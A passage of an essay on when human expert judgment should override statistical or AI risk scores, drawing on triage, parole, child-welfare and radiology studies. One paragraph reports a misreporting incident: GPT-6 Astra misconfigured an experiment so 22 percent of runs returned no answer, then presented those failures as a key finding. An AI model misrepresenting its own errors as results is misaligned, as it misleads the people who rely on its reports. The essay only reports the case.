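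People often feel confident because their evidence is consistent, whatever its quality. Suppose a recruiter thinks a candidate has a 50 percent chance of doing well, then reads a glowing reference of a kind that good employees get twice as often as bad ones. The odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67 percent. If two more such references arrive and all three are independent, the odds rise to 8:1, or 89 percent. If all three writers are repeating one manager's opinion, the chance is still 67 percent, but the recruiter will probably feel surer because the references agree.

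People also can't tell by introspection where an intuition came from, because a skilled judgment and a bad guess both just come to mind. Kahneman and Klein accept that experts can be good at noticing when a situation is odd, but not at noticing when their own intuition is faulty. Weather forecasters and engineers do tend to know their limits, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer direct consequences when they are wrong. An agency that allows overrides whenever staff feel certain will therefore get them from unskilled people as well as skilled ones. It would do better to ask what each person has had the chance to learn, and how their earlier overrides turned out.

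### Can a model learn what an expert cannot say?

Even a skilled nurse may have no special claim to deference if a model can learn the same skill. One traditional reply is that programmers can't write rules for knowledge that experts can't state. That was a serious objection to systems built on hand-written rules, but it has much less force against models that learn from examples.

Polanyi's bicycle shows why a skill that its owner can't describe may still have an exact description. A cyclist who goes around a bend at speed v, leaning at an angle θ, stays balanced if the radius of the turn is about

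r = v² / (g × tan θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. At 5 meters per second and a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14 meters. Cyclists make such turns without knowing the equation, and a physicist can write it down without being able to ride.

Kahneman and Klein make the same concession in their defense of intuition. They insist that it involves no magic and that valid cues must be specifiable, at least in principle, even if the expert doesn't know what they are.

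Starting by asking experts how they decide may be a mistake. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a set of online notes, suggests that clinicians may have little insight into how they decide, so the factors they name may not be the ones they use. Goldberg's equations avoided this problem by copying clinicians' ratings without using their explanations. Spangher and colleagues' best models also learned directly from readers' choices.

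The range of information that machines can read keeps growing. Goldberg still needed his facts in numerical form, but language models can work from ordinary prose, including a nurse's notes. Recht points out that in 1986 Meehl described even machine recognition of printed characters as barely functional, while language models can now process detailed health records.

Recent tests on professional work give a mixed picture of how much judgment these models have acquired. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built a benchmark called GDPval from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. The best models' work was already approaching the experts' in quality. The Remote Labor Index uses a stricter standard, which is whether a paying client would accept an AI agent's work on a whole freelance project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant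 Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on only 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out, and that newer models meet it on substantially more.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work and graded the results by hand, using the standards it applies to employees. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Given many samples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean one. But Epoch had already dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

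*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch's work in November. All six also fell short of the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

If nobody can describe a skill, a model would have to learn it from examples, so weakness at learning from examples matters here. Still, the results are evidence against any claim that professional judgment is permanently out of reach for models. They concern the quality of finished work, so they do not show whether a model reading case notes could predict which patient will deteriorate or which parolee will reoffend.

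### What somebody still has to notice

A model that has learned everything a nurse knows about sick infants still needs information about the particular infant being treated. Recht notes that a clinician may be indispensable for observing and recording a patient's behavior or facial expression. At the hotline, a language model could take account of the visiting relative if a screener typed the visit into the notes. But someone first has to hear about the visit, perhaps by asking who else is in the house, and recognize that it is worth writing down.

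Choosing what to ask is a skill. Kahneman and Klein say that one mark of real expertise is the ability to recognize when a situation is abnormal. Their example is physicians who realize that a case fits no familiar category and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis.

Technology could also take over some of this work. A hospital could install cameras in its waiting room, and a county could let a model listen to calls or question callers. The model would then have to recognize when something was wrong, and one of Epoch's October tasks shows how that can fail. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It had evidence of the faulty setup in its own results, but it presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This was one error by a model that OpenAI has since replaced, but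 more data alone would not have prevented it.

A language model's ability to read prose also does not improve a proxy outcome such as supervisors' ratings. According to Kahneman and Klein, a formula needs a reliable, measurable outcome, well-chosen variables, a body of similar cases and conditions that do not change too fast. A language model reduces the need to choose variables in advance, but it still needs the other three.

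### Losing the skill to correct the score

People can correct a score only if they keep the skill to do so. Recht warns that practitioners who defer too much to their apps will lose expertise, and that the drudgery of following mechanical rules makes them complacent. He cites a 2011 book by Klein but gives no measurements. Kahneman and Klein cite research from 1999 and 2000 on automation bias, the tendency of operators to become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. That research is evidence that people lose attention, but not that they lose skill, since an inattentive nurse might still recognize an infection if she looked.

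Their conditions for learning do give a reason to expect skill to fade. Suppose a nurse assesses 2,000 patients a year, and the hospital brings in a system that handles 95 percent of them and passes her the rest. That leaves her 100 patients to practice on. Since these are mostly unusual cases, she also sees fewer of the ordinary patients who taught her to recognize unusual ones. She may feel as confident as ever, so the hospital cannot rely on asking her to detect the decline.

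The loss matters less where there was little skill. Kahneman and Klein say algorithms should take over personal lending, because defaults are rare and hard to foresee. They say that formulas have made loan decisions fairer, faster and cheaper, and a bank has little reason to preserve a loan officer's hunches about who looks reliable. A hospital has more to lose in triage, including its best chance of noticing when new kinds of patients make the model's predictions worse. It could protect nurses' skill by having them record their judgment before they see the score, then telling them what happened to the patient.

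## The case that some decisions are not predictions

Suppose a man has served two years of a ten-year sentence for killing a stranger while driving drunk, and the parole board knows he will never commit another crime. The board would still have to decide whether two years is enough punishment, and no forecast would help with that. Defenders of formulas and defenders of expertise mostly disagree about which predicts better. Other critics of scoring argue that accuracy is the wrong test for decisions like this one. They make four main arguments, only some of which support leaving each case to a person.

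### Aims that the score leaves out

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain when a forecast is all that a decision-maker needs. Their example is whether to carry an umbrella. Let X be the action, Y the outcome and π(X, Y) the payoff. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X).

The last factor, ∂Y/∂X, is the effect of the action on the outcome. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, so this factor is zero and the second term disappears. The first term is the direct benefit of the umbrella, which depends on whether it rains, so the only thing missing is a weather forecast.

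A forecast of rain can settle whether to take an umbrella because people know what they want from one. Parole boards have no agreed payoff function. They may care about public safety, but also about desert, mercy and the prisoner's family. A legitimate aim that the predicted outcome leaves out is called an omitted payoff. Suppose a board counts a new crime as 100 units of harm and another year in prison as 15. Two men each have a 20 percent chance of reoffending that year. The expected harm from releasing either one is 20 units, so the board keeps both. Then it learns that one of them is dying, and decides that preventing him from dying at home would add 10 units of harm. Keeping him in prison now does 25 units of harm, so the board should release him, even if his risk of reoffending is still 20 percent.

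How much a risk score leaves out depends on what the law requires judges to consider. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judges, discusses a 2018 study of American bail decisions. The law required those judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be rearrested, so there were fewer aims that a score could leave out.

A proxy outcome causes a different error, because it measures the right aim badly. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, describe ImpactPro, a tool that predicts healthcare costs to help decide which patients enter a program for people at high medical risk. Patients with poor access to care can cost less than equally sick patients who see doctors often, so the tool can rank them too low. Better data on illness could fix this error, but a parole board would still have to judge how much weight to give mercy, however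 good its data.

The obvious reply is that an agency should name its other aims and weigh them openly. Kleinberg and colleagues' proposal for hip and knee replacements illustrates what this requires. They used Medicare records to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery, and counted those operations as futile. They estimated that giving the places of the riskiest 10 percent to healthier patients would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. On these two effects alone, the swap would be worthwhile only if a futile operation were at least 3.7 times as bad as a needless postponement.

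Wang and colleagues object that survivors can still have severe complications, and that patients differ in how much they value the surgery and how much risk they will accept. A hospital could account for these omitted payoffs by asking its patients, so the objection doesn't require a surgeon to overrule the score. Leaving omitted aims to an official's discretion also makes them harder to check, because a release out of mercy can look the same in the records as one out of favoritism.

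### Values without a common scale

Weighing options openly requires a common scale, and the philosopher Ruth Chang denies that one always exists. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, she rejects two claims of what she calls "the standard view": that units of value can measure how far apart two ranked options are, and that any two options are either equally good or one is better.

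Suppose an agency has to place a girl either with her grandmother, whom she adores but who lives in a cramped apartment far from the girl's school, or with experienced foster parents who live next to the school. The agency knows how each placement would turn out, and neither seems better overall. If the two were equally good, any improvement to the foster home would make it the better choice. But few people would think that a slightly bigger bedroom there settles the matter. If it doesn't, the placements were not equally good to begin with. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

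This could have other explanations: one home may be better though nobody can tell which, "better" may be too vague to decide the case, or the two homes may not be comparable at all. Chang has argued against the last explanation. She imagines a foster home so bad that the grandmother's is plainly better, then improves it in small steps until it becomes the good foster home. She thinks no small step could make two comparable options incomparable, so the good foster home is comparable with the grandmother's too. Critics reply that similar reasoning would prove that removing one grain at a time never destroys a heap of sand.

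Chang's own explanation is that the two homes are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She argues in *Human in the Loop!* that the other explanations would make it permissible to flip a coin, but that if the homes are on a par, the person choosing has to commit to one. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes an app her team is prototyping, which identifies hard choices, takes the user through the values involved and asks for such a commitment.

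Ordinary software has no way to represent parity. Suppose a program rates the grandmother 8 for attachment and 4 for schooling, rates the foster parents 5 and 7, and gives both values equal weight. Each home scores 6. If the foster parents' rating for schooling rises to 7.1, they win by 0.05. A program could instead list every option that no other option beats on all counts, but the list might include a home that is excellent for schooling and terrible in every other way. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built to optimize several objectives cannot identify incommensurable options, and that putting a human in the loop is often not enough to fix this.

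A partial remedy is to give the program a range of weights. Suppose attachment could deserve anything from 40 to 60 percent of the weight. At 40 percent the foster parents win by 6.2 to 5.6, and at 60 percent the grandmother wins by 6.4 to 5.8. Raising the schooling rating to 7.1 doesn't change either result, so the program can treat the choice as unresolved and pass it to a person. Chang would say that a range of weights represents indeterminacy rather than parity, but an agency could use the method without settling that dispute.

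Chang thinks machines should bring people in when a choice is hard. She does not want to ban machines from making decisions, and she thinks such a ban would fail. According to Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an article based on an interview with her, forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts the values at stake, and acting on such rankings at scale leads to misalignment.

Her opponents can reply that an agency's decisions reveal a trade-off rate even if it never states one, as the man's decision about a biopsy did. If caseworkers make a fresh commitment in each case, one may favor relatives and another schools, so where a child lives will depend on who handles the file. With a stated rate, the agency would at least treat similar children alike.

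This reply is compatible with much of what Chang says. If two options are on a par, reason does not determine a rate, but a legislature can still adopt one. Chang wrote in the New Statesman (2021) that many choices between government policies are on a par. Lawmakers could therefore commit publicly to placing children with relatives in close cases, and a caseworker or a program could apply that commitment. A hip replacement is different because the choice is mainly the patient's, so the hospital should ask them.

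It may not always be right for a person to carry the burden of responsibility. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it is sometimes welcome when a machine's decision leaves nobody fully responsible.

### Rules and the individual case

An older objection is that general rules fit some people badly. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes equity as correcting a law where its generality makes it go wrong. The judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had known about the case.

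Equity differs from Meehl's broken-leg case, in which a new fact makes the forecast wrong. Suppose a housing agency turns away applicants with a history of unpaid rent, because many of them fall behind again. One woman has that history because she spent the rent money on her son's funeral. Even if the agency's formula predicts her risk correctly, an official could reasonably decide that the agency never meant to exclude people like her.

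Many people make a related demand when they ask officials to treat them as individuals. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines several versions of this idea. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen connects it with using all the relevant information reasonably available, statistical or not. A model could meet that standard even when a hurried official fails to.

Another version of the argument concerns the kind of evidence used. Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, infers from this that the screen is blue. A friend walks past, and it looks blue to her. If the screen wasn't blue, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend's mistake would suggest a problem with her eyesight. Statistics about a group are like the owner's evidence, because they would be the same whatever a particular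 person had done. If courts punished people on that basis, obeying the law would not protect anyone from punishment.

Huq accepts that the difference between group statistics and evidence about the individual can matter when officials blame someone for a past act, but not when they make a prediction. On his view, a parole board could use group statistics to estimate whether a man will reoffend, but it should have evidence about the man himself to find that he attacked a guard last year.

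A parole board member who tries to look at "the man himself" is also comparing him with earlier prisoners, usually fewer of them than the formula used. People who demand individual treatment sometimes overlook this and assume that a person judges each case on its own. Bradford Hill gave a similar answer to the claim that every patient is unique.

Hill's answer works against the claim that people can forecast without generalizing. It is weaker against the case for equity, because the official who excuses the grieving mother isn't making a forecast. The reason for excusing her does generalize in another way, since it would apply equally to anyone else who missed rent to pay for a child's funeral. The agency could add an exception to its rule, but it would still need someone to decide the next unforeseen case.

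### The charge of illegitimacy

Wang and colleagues make a broader case against what they call "predictive optimization", which is using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight of the most consequential. They argue that seven flaws recur.

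| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move, so help with coursework would achieve little |
| The proxy differs from the aim | A tool predicts healthcare costs in place of medical need |
| The tool's data come from a different population | In some places that used one bail tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
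| Social outcomes are hard to predict | The company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis tool, but a 2021 study found 0.63 |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | A calibrated score cannot give two groups the same false-positive rate if their outcome rates differ |
| People cannot effectively contest decisions | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
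| People change their behavior to suit the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys gave patients less reason to look after the ones they had |

The unequal errors follow from arithmetic. Suppose a calibrated score assigns everyone a risk of either 60 or 10 percent, and an agency flags everyone at 60 percent. In one group of 100 people, 50 are at 60 percent, and the agency flags 20 of the 65 who would do no harm, or 31 percent. In another group of 100, only 20 are at 60 percent, and the agency flags 8 of the 80 who would do no harm, or 10 percent. Better engineering cannot remove this gap as long as the score is calibrated but imperfect and the groups' outcome rates differ.

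Wang and colleagues concluded in their 2023 draft that these systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to show that a tool avoids the flaws. Until now, critics have had to show that it doesn't. In their 2024 abstract, they instead described the concerns as serious enough to make predictive optimization "fail on its own terms".

The evidence is stronger for some tools than others. For Velogica, which scores applicants for life insurance, Wang and colleagues had only partial or circumstantial evidence of each of the seven flaws. They attribute this partly to a lack of transparency and research. They tested the tools mainly against the developers' claims, not against the people or rules the tools replaced. A parole board, for example, also has trouble predicting social outcomes and may be no easier to challenge.

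Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) view algorithms much more favorably in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*. They calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each would bring large benefits at no net cost to the government. They conclude that governments should invest in developing and testing such tools, but not necessarily deploy these particular ones widely. Together with the seven flaws, their findings are a good reason to require evidence before an agency adopts a tool, but a weak reason to presume that human judgment would do better.

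Wang and colleagues propose more than a return to human judgment. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority to categories of people, such as health workers and the elderly. Age was partly a stand-in for the risk of death. Health workers came early both because of their risk and because people felt they deserved it. The public could understand the categories, argue about them, and work out roughly when their turn would come. But organized groups can lobby for priority. For other scarce goods, such as college places, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

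Some lawyers propose a right to a human decision, and European data-protection law already contains a version of it. Huq considers whether such a right would make decisions more accurate, let people take part and hear reasons, ensure that they are treated as individuals, or benefit society more widely. He finds that none of these justifies a general right. He points out that governments already make many decisions without giving reasons, and that being quickly ranked by a powerful stranger may be more humiliating than receiving an impersonal decision from a machine.

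Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, and he uses the term broadly. Besides giving probabilities that match outcome rates, the tool must not depend on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance.

### Which arguments need a human decider?

People who demand a human decision often want a hearing. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. Taylor needed a way to point out the error and get the decision changed. A language model could take such an objection and check it against the records, so a hearing does not strictly require a person.

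Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right, modeled on due process, to challenge AI decisions. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, argues that the European right to a human decision has failed in all its aims, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should support human agency in other ways.

The remedy for omitted payoffs and bad proxies is a better objective, and for most of the seven flaws it is a better tool or a public rule. Parity does require human beings to choose, but the choice usually belongs to the patient or the legislature rather than the official handling the case.

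Equity and mercy are different, because nobody can write down every exception in advance. Huq argues that mercy is a poor basis for a right to a human decision, since nobody is entitled to mercy. But a state may still have good reason to keep someone who can grant it. Huq also thinks that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component. His reason was partly technical, and it has weakened since 2020, because language models can now write a competent argument for or against releasing a dying prisoner. But being able to argue for mercy doesn't give a program the authority to forgive part of a sentence on the public's behalf. A parole board has that authority, and the public can hold its members to account for how they use it.

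This is a reason to let the board make the final decision even if it forecasts worse than the score does. The board should still take the score's forecast into account, because a board considering mercy for a dying man needs the best available estimate of the danger he poses.

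## Do experts know something the model does not? Tests and evidence from medical triage

A parole board can have the authority to grant mercy even if its members forecast badly. But a triage nurse is justified in overruling a risk score only if she knows something about the patient that the score leaves out, and if it matters to what the hospital does next. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly in medicine, where outcomes often appear within days and hospitals keep detailed records.

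Let X stand for the facts a model uses, Y for the outcome and H for the human's judgment. The human has residual expertise if H still helps to predict Y once X is fixed. If she has none, then

P(Y | X, H) = P(Y | X),

and anyone who has the model's inputs can ignore her opinion when making a forecast.

Comparing a doctor's accuracy with a model's won't show whether the doctor knows something the model does not. Suppose the model is right for 80 percent of patients and the doctor for only 65 percent. The doctor may weigh the recorded facts inconsistently and still learn, by talking to patients, that some of them take blood thinners. If the model omits this information, adding it could produce better forecasts than either the doctor or the model makes alone, which researchers call complementarity.

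### Swapping the doctors' decisions

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) test whether doctors use information that a model lacks, without needing a theory of how doctors think. They pair patients whose model inputs are the same or nearly the same. For each pair, they toss a coin and, on heads, swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients. They count the mistakes in the shuffled data, then repeat the tosses and the count 1,000 times. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the model's inputs, a swap would be as likely to remove mistakes as to add them, and the real decisions would look like one more shuffle. If the real decisions contain fewer mistakes than nearly all the shuffles, the doctors were probably using other information.

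The researchers ran the test on 3,617 people who came to three American emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, turns nine facts, such as blood pressure, fainting and liver disease, into a number from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. Alur and colleagues treated an admission as a prediction of a bad outcome, defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to the hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

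In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients with a bad outcome whom the rule admits. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it sends home.

| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
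| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score looks at least as good as the doctors here. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have caught almost as many bad outcomes with fewer needless admissions. The last rule has the highest accuracy, but it would have sent home 27 percent of the patients who came to harm, so few hospitals would want it.

The researchers still found residual expertise with the swap test. They formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched exactly on all nine facts. A swap can change the number of mistakes only if the doctors admitted just one of the two patients and just one had a bad outcome, which was true of 44 pairs. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. Doctors with no extra information would have split these pairs about evenly. With only 100 pairs, the split was five to one, which could have been luck.

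Because the paired patients matched exactly on the nine facts, no formula using only those facts could have told them apart. A formula using more facts might have done so. For example, blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the Glasgow-Blatchford score does not include them. If the doctors were using that information, the hospital could add a question about blood thinners to its intake form. The test does not distinguish this kind of unrecorded information from tacit knowledge that a doctor could never put on a form.

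The doctors' decisions may also have influenced the outcomes. An admitted patient has more opportunity to receive an urgent procedure than one sent home, and receiving it would make the admission look wise afterward. Alur and colleagues answer that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and that they could see which discharged patients came back. That reduces the selective-labels problem but doesn't remove it, since a specialist may be more willing to perform a procedure on someone who has already been admitted.

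### Patients the model cannot tell apart

Exact matching works only when a model uses few facts. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, found that even nine facts divided 2,893 of the bleeding patients into 669 groups, most with a handful of members. With X-rays there would be no matches at all. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for larger groups of patients who differ on paper but whom no model in a chosen class can usefully rank. A group qualifies if, within it,

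|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

for every model f in the class. Here Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small number. If H does covary with Y inside such a group, the human is supplying something that none of those models can. The researchers prove that a straight-line prediction from H then has a mean squared error at least 4 × Cov(H, Y)² lower than any model in the class, give or take 2α.

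This finding is weaker than the swap test's, because a model outside the class might do what the human does. But a hospital can use the groups to decide when to ask a doctor.

For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues used all short decision trees as their class of models and got seven groups of patients. The doctors' decisions were still correlated with outcomes within groups. But using those decisions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136 on 724 new patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

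Asking the doctor about only some patients looked more promising. One policy left a single group of patients to the doctors and automated the other 86 percent of decisions. It admitted 97.4 percent of the patients who came to harm and cut needless admissions from 77.0 to 53.6 percent of those who did not. The researchers warn that guidelines call for admitting at least 99 percent of patients who come to harm. They also tested 2,187 possible policies on the same 724 patients, so a policy that stands out would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

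Alur, Raghavan and Shah applied the method to 500 chest X-rays that eight algorithms and three radiologists had checked for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. They judged the answers against the majority view of five other radiologists. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse on 148 of the X-rays, and on those the radiologists had a higher Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of accuracy, than every algorithm. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9 percent of the patients in this group who had no collapse, while the algorithms cleared none.

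That measure gives zero to any rule that labels everybody the same, even if nearly everybody has the condition. But the algorithms made about as many mistakes as two of the radiologists and fewer than the third. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not, so each algorithm made 42 mistakes. The three radiologists made 41, 51 and 41, because they also missed some real collapses.

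The first radiologist did have useful information. When the radiologist reported a collapsed lung in this group, the panel found one 79 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent when the radiologist reported none. But a 49 percent chance of a collapsed lung is still a good reason to treat the patient as if there were one. The radiologists also saw only the X-ray, which the model had too, so a better algorithm might find the same information in the image.

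### When knowing more changes nothing

At the child-welfare hotline, a worker's better estimate mattered only if it crossed the threshold for investigating. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* gives a formula for how much such knowledge is worth. Let p_h be the risk after hearing the human's view h, and R(a, p) the expected reward from action a when the risk is p. Let a₀ be the action the model alone would recommend. Boundary regret is

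BR = Σ P(h) × [max R(a, p_h) − R(a₀, p_h)],

where the sum runs over everything the human might say and the maximum over the available actions. The bracket is the loss from sticking with the model's action after hearing the human. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* proves that BR equals the value of consulting the human.

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of serious illness at 0.30. One time in three, the nurse's view would raise that estimate to 0.50, and otherwise it would lower it to 0.20. A correct discharge is worth 2, a correct admission is worth 3, and a mistake is worth 0. The hospital should admit anyone whose risk is above 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.40, so it would discharge this patient if it used the model alone.

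If the nurse lowers the risk estimate to 0.20, discharge is still the better choice, so her view does not change the decision. If she raises it to 0.50, admitting the patient is worth 0.50 × 3 = 1.5 and discharging is worth 0.50 × 2 = 1.0, so following the model would lose 0.5. She raises it to 0.50 one time in three, so consulting her is worth about 0.17 per patient.

If a correct discharge is worth 1 and a correct admission 5, the threshold falls to 1/6, or about 0.17. The hospital then admits the patient whether the probability is 0.30, 0.50 or 0.20, so her view adds no value to this decision, even though she knows as much as before.

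The same paper tests this on chest X-rays, using an image model and five radiologists who each looked for five conditions. Each of the 25 reader-task pairs was evaluated on about 350 X-rays, with the majority view of the other four radiologists taken as the truth. The table compares three reward settings. Its third column gives the average correlation between how much a radiologist's view improved the forecast and how much it was worth to the decision. The last column covers the 10% of cases in which the radiologist and the model disagreed most.

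| Reward setting | Threshold for acting | Correlation | Strongest disagreements with no decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct calls count equally | 50% | +0.48 | 11% |
| Finding disease counts five times as much | 17% | −0.05 | 28% |
| A correct all-clear counts five times as much | 83% | −0.11 | 97% |

In the last setting, only seven of the 25 pairs included a case where the radiologist's view had any value. The radiologists, images and model were the same in every setting.

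The difference matters when radiologists have time to review only some cases. In the equal-reward setting, when radiologists reviewed one X-ray in ten, choosing cases by boundary regret raised the average reward by 0.088. Choosing those closest to the threshold raised it by 0.074. Choosing those where the radiologist's view would most improve the forecast raised it by 0.046, compared with 0.039 for picking at random.

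These results show that residual expertise can be useless, but not that it usually is in a hospital. It was nearly always useless when a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a missed disease, but hospitals more often have the opposite priority. When finding disease counted five times as much as avoiding a false alarm, the radiologist's view still had some value in 72 percent of the strongest disagreements.

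*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* also states several limits. Boundary regret is a ceiling on the value of consulting the nurse, because a hospital still has to obtain her view, act on it and pay for her time. The estimates depend on accurate probabilities. In one simulation, a systematic error in the model's probabilities made about half of the worthless consultations look valuable. The formula also assumes a fixed list of actions. In the second example, the nurse's view was worth nothing when the only choices were to admit or discharge, but it might be worth a lot if she could also order a blood test or keep the patient for another hour.

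### Testing for heart attacks

Doctors who have information that a model lacks can still make worse decisions than the model if they handle the rest of the evidence badly. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) looked for this in 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital from 2010 to 2015, in which doctors decided whether to test each patient for a blocked coronary artery. The definitive test, catheterization, costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause kidney failure or a stroke, but missing a blockage can be fatal.

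The researchers trained a model on two-thirds of the data to predict what a test would find, using only what the hospital had on record when the doctor decided. In the remaining third, they looked for groups of patients whom the doctors had treated as lower or higher risk than the model predicted. They then checked what happened to these patients rather than assuming that the model was right.

The doctors both overtested and undertested. Of the tests they ordered, 62 percent cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained, although testing as a whole looked like good value at $89,714. Many high-risk patients went untested. Over the next 30 days, these patients had major cardiac events at rates well above the level that clinical guidelines treat as a reason to test, and a third of the events led to death.

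The doctors had some information that the model lacked. For some patients, the researchers had electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity that doctors see but the main model did not use. Adding them lowered the predicted risk for 97.5 percent of these patients. The main model had therefore overestimated the risk, and simply comparing doctors' decisions with its predictions would have counted some sensible decisions as mistakes.

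Better evidence comes from comparing shifts, because doctors tested more on some shifts than on others and patients did not choose their shift. Across all patients, arriving during a high-testing shift made no clear difference to health. Among patients the model rated as high-risk, it lowered mortality over the following year by 2.5 percentage points, or 32 percent. If doctors had left these patients untested for good reasons that the model could not see, more testing should not have reduced their mortality so much.

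Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors rely on too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. The number of patients doctors overlook is much less certain. In the researchers' simulations, the number who should have been tested but weren't ranged from 15.6 to 99.5 percent of the number who were tested.

### Giving radiologists the model's prediction

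The doctors in the heart study never saw the model's prediction. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors who do see a prediction combine it with what they know and do better than either the doctor or the model alone. The study used 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 patients. Every radiologist saw the chest X-rays, and the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI prediction, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray, while the history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

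Five specialists set the standard for a correct answer, and by that standard the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86 percent of them, so each prediction contained useful information that the other lacked.

The history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4 percent closer to the standard on average. Part of this small gain may exist because the specialists who set the standard had also read the history. The AI's predictions produced no average improvement, although the radiologists took them into account, moving their answers 18 percent closer to the AI's. Seeing the prediction made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that the patient did not have the condition, and less accurate when it was unsure.

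Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds).

An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that she did not already have. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, even though the prediction and their opinion came from the same X-ray. If a radiologist notices a faint shadow and the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, the prediction should hardly change her mind, but the radiologists tended to count the shadow twice.

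With radiologists like these, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction. Training a system to make that split is called learning to defer. Their estimates also imply that if radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI's help.

Experience changes how radiologists use an AI tool, though not necessarily for the better. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84 percent of the AI's positive findings and 97 percent of its negative ones. They rejected 30 percent of the positive findings at first and 12 percent by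 the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have started checking it less carefully, and we can't tell which from the rejection rate alone.

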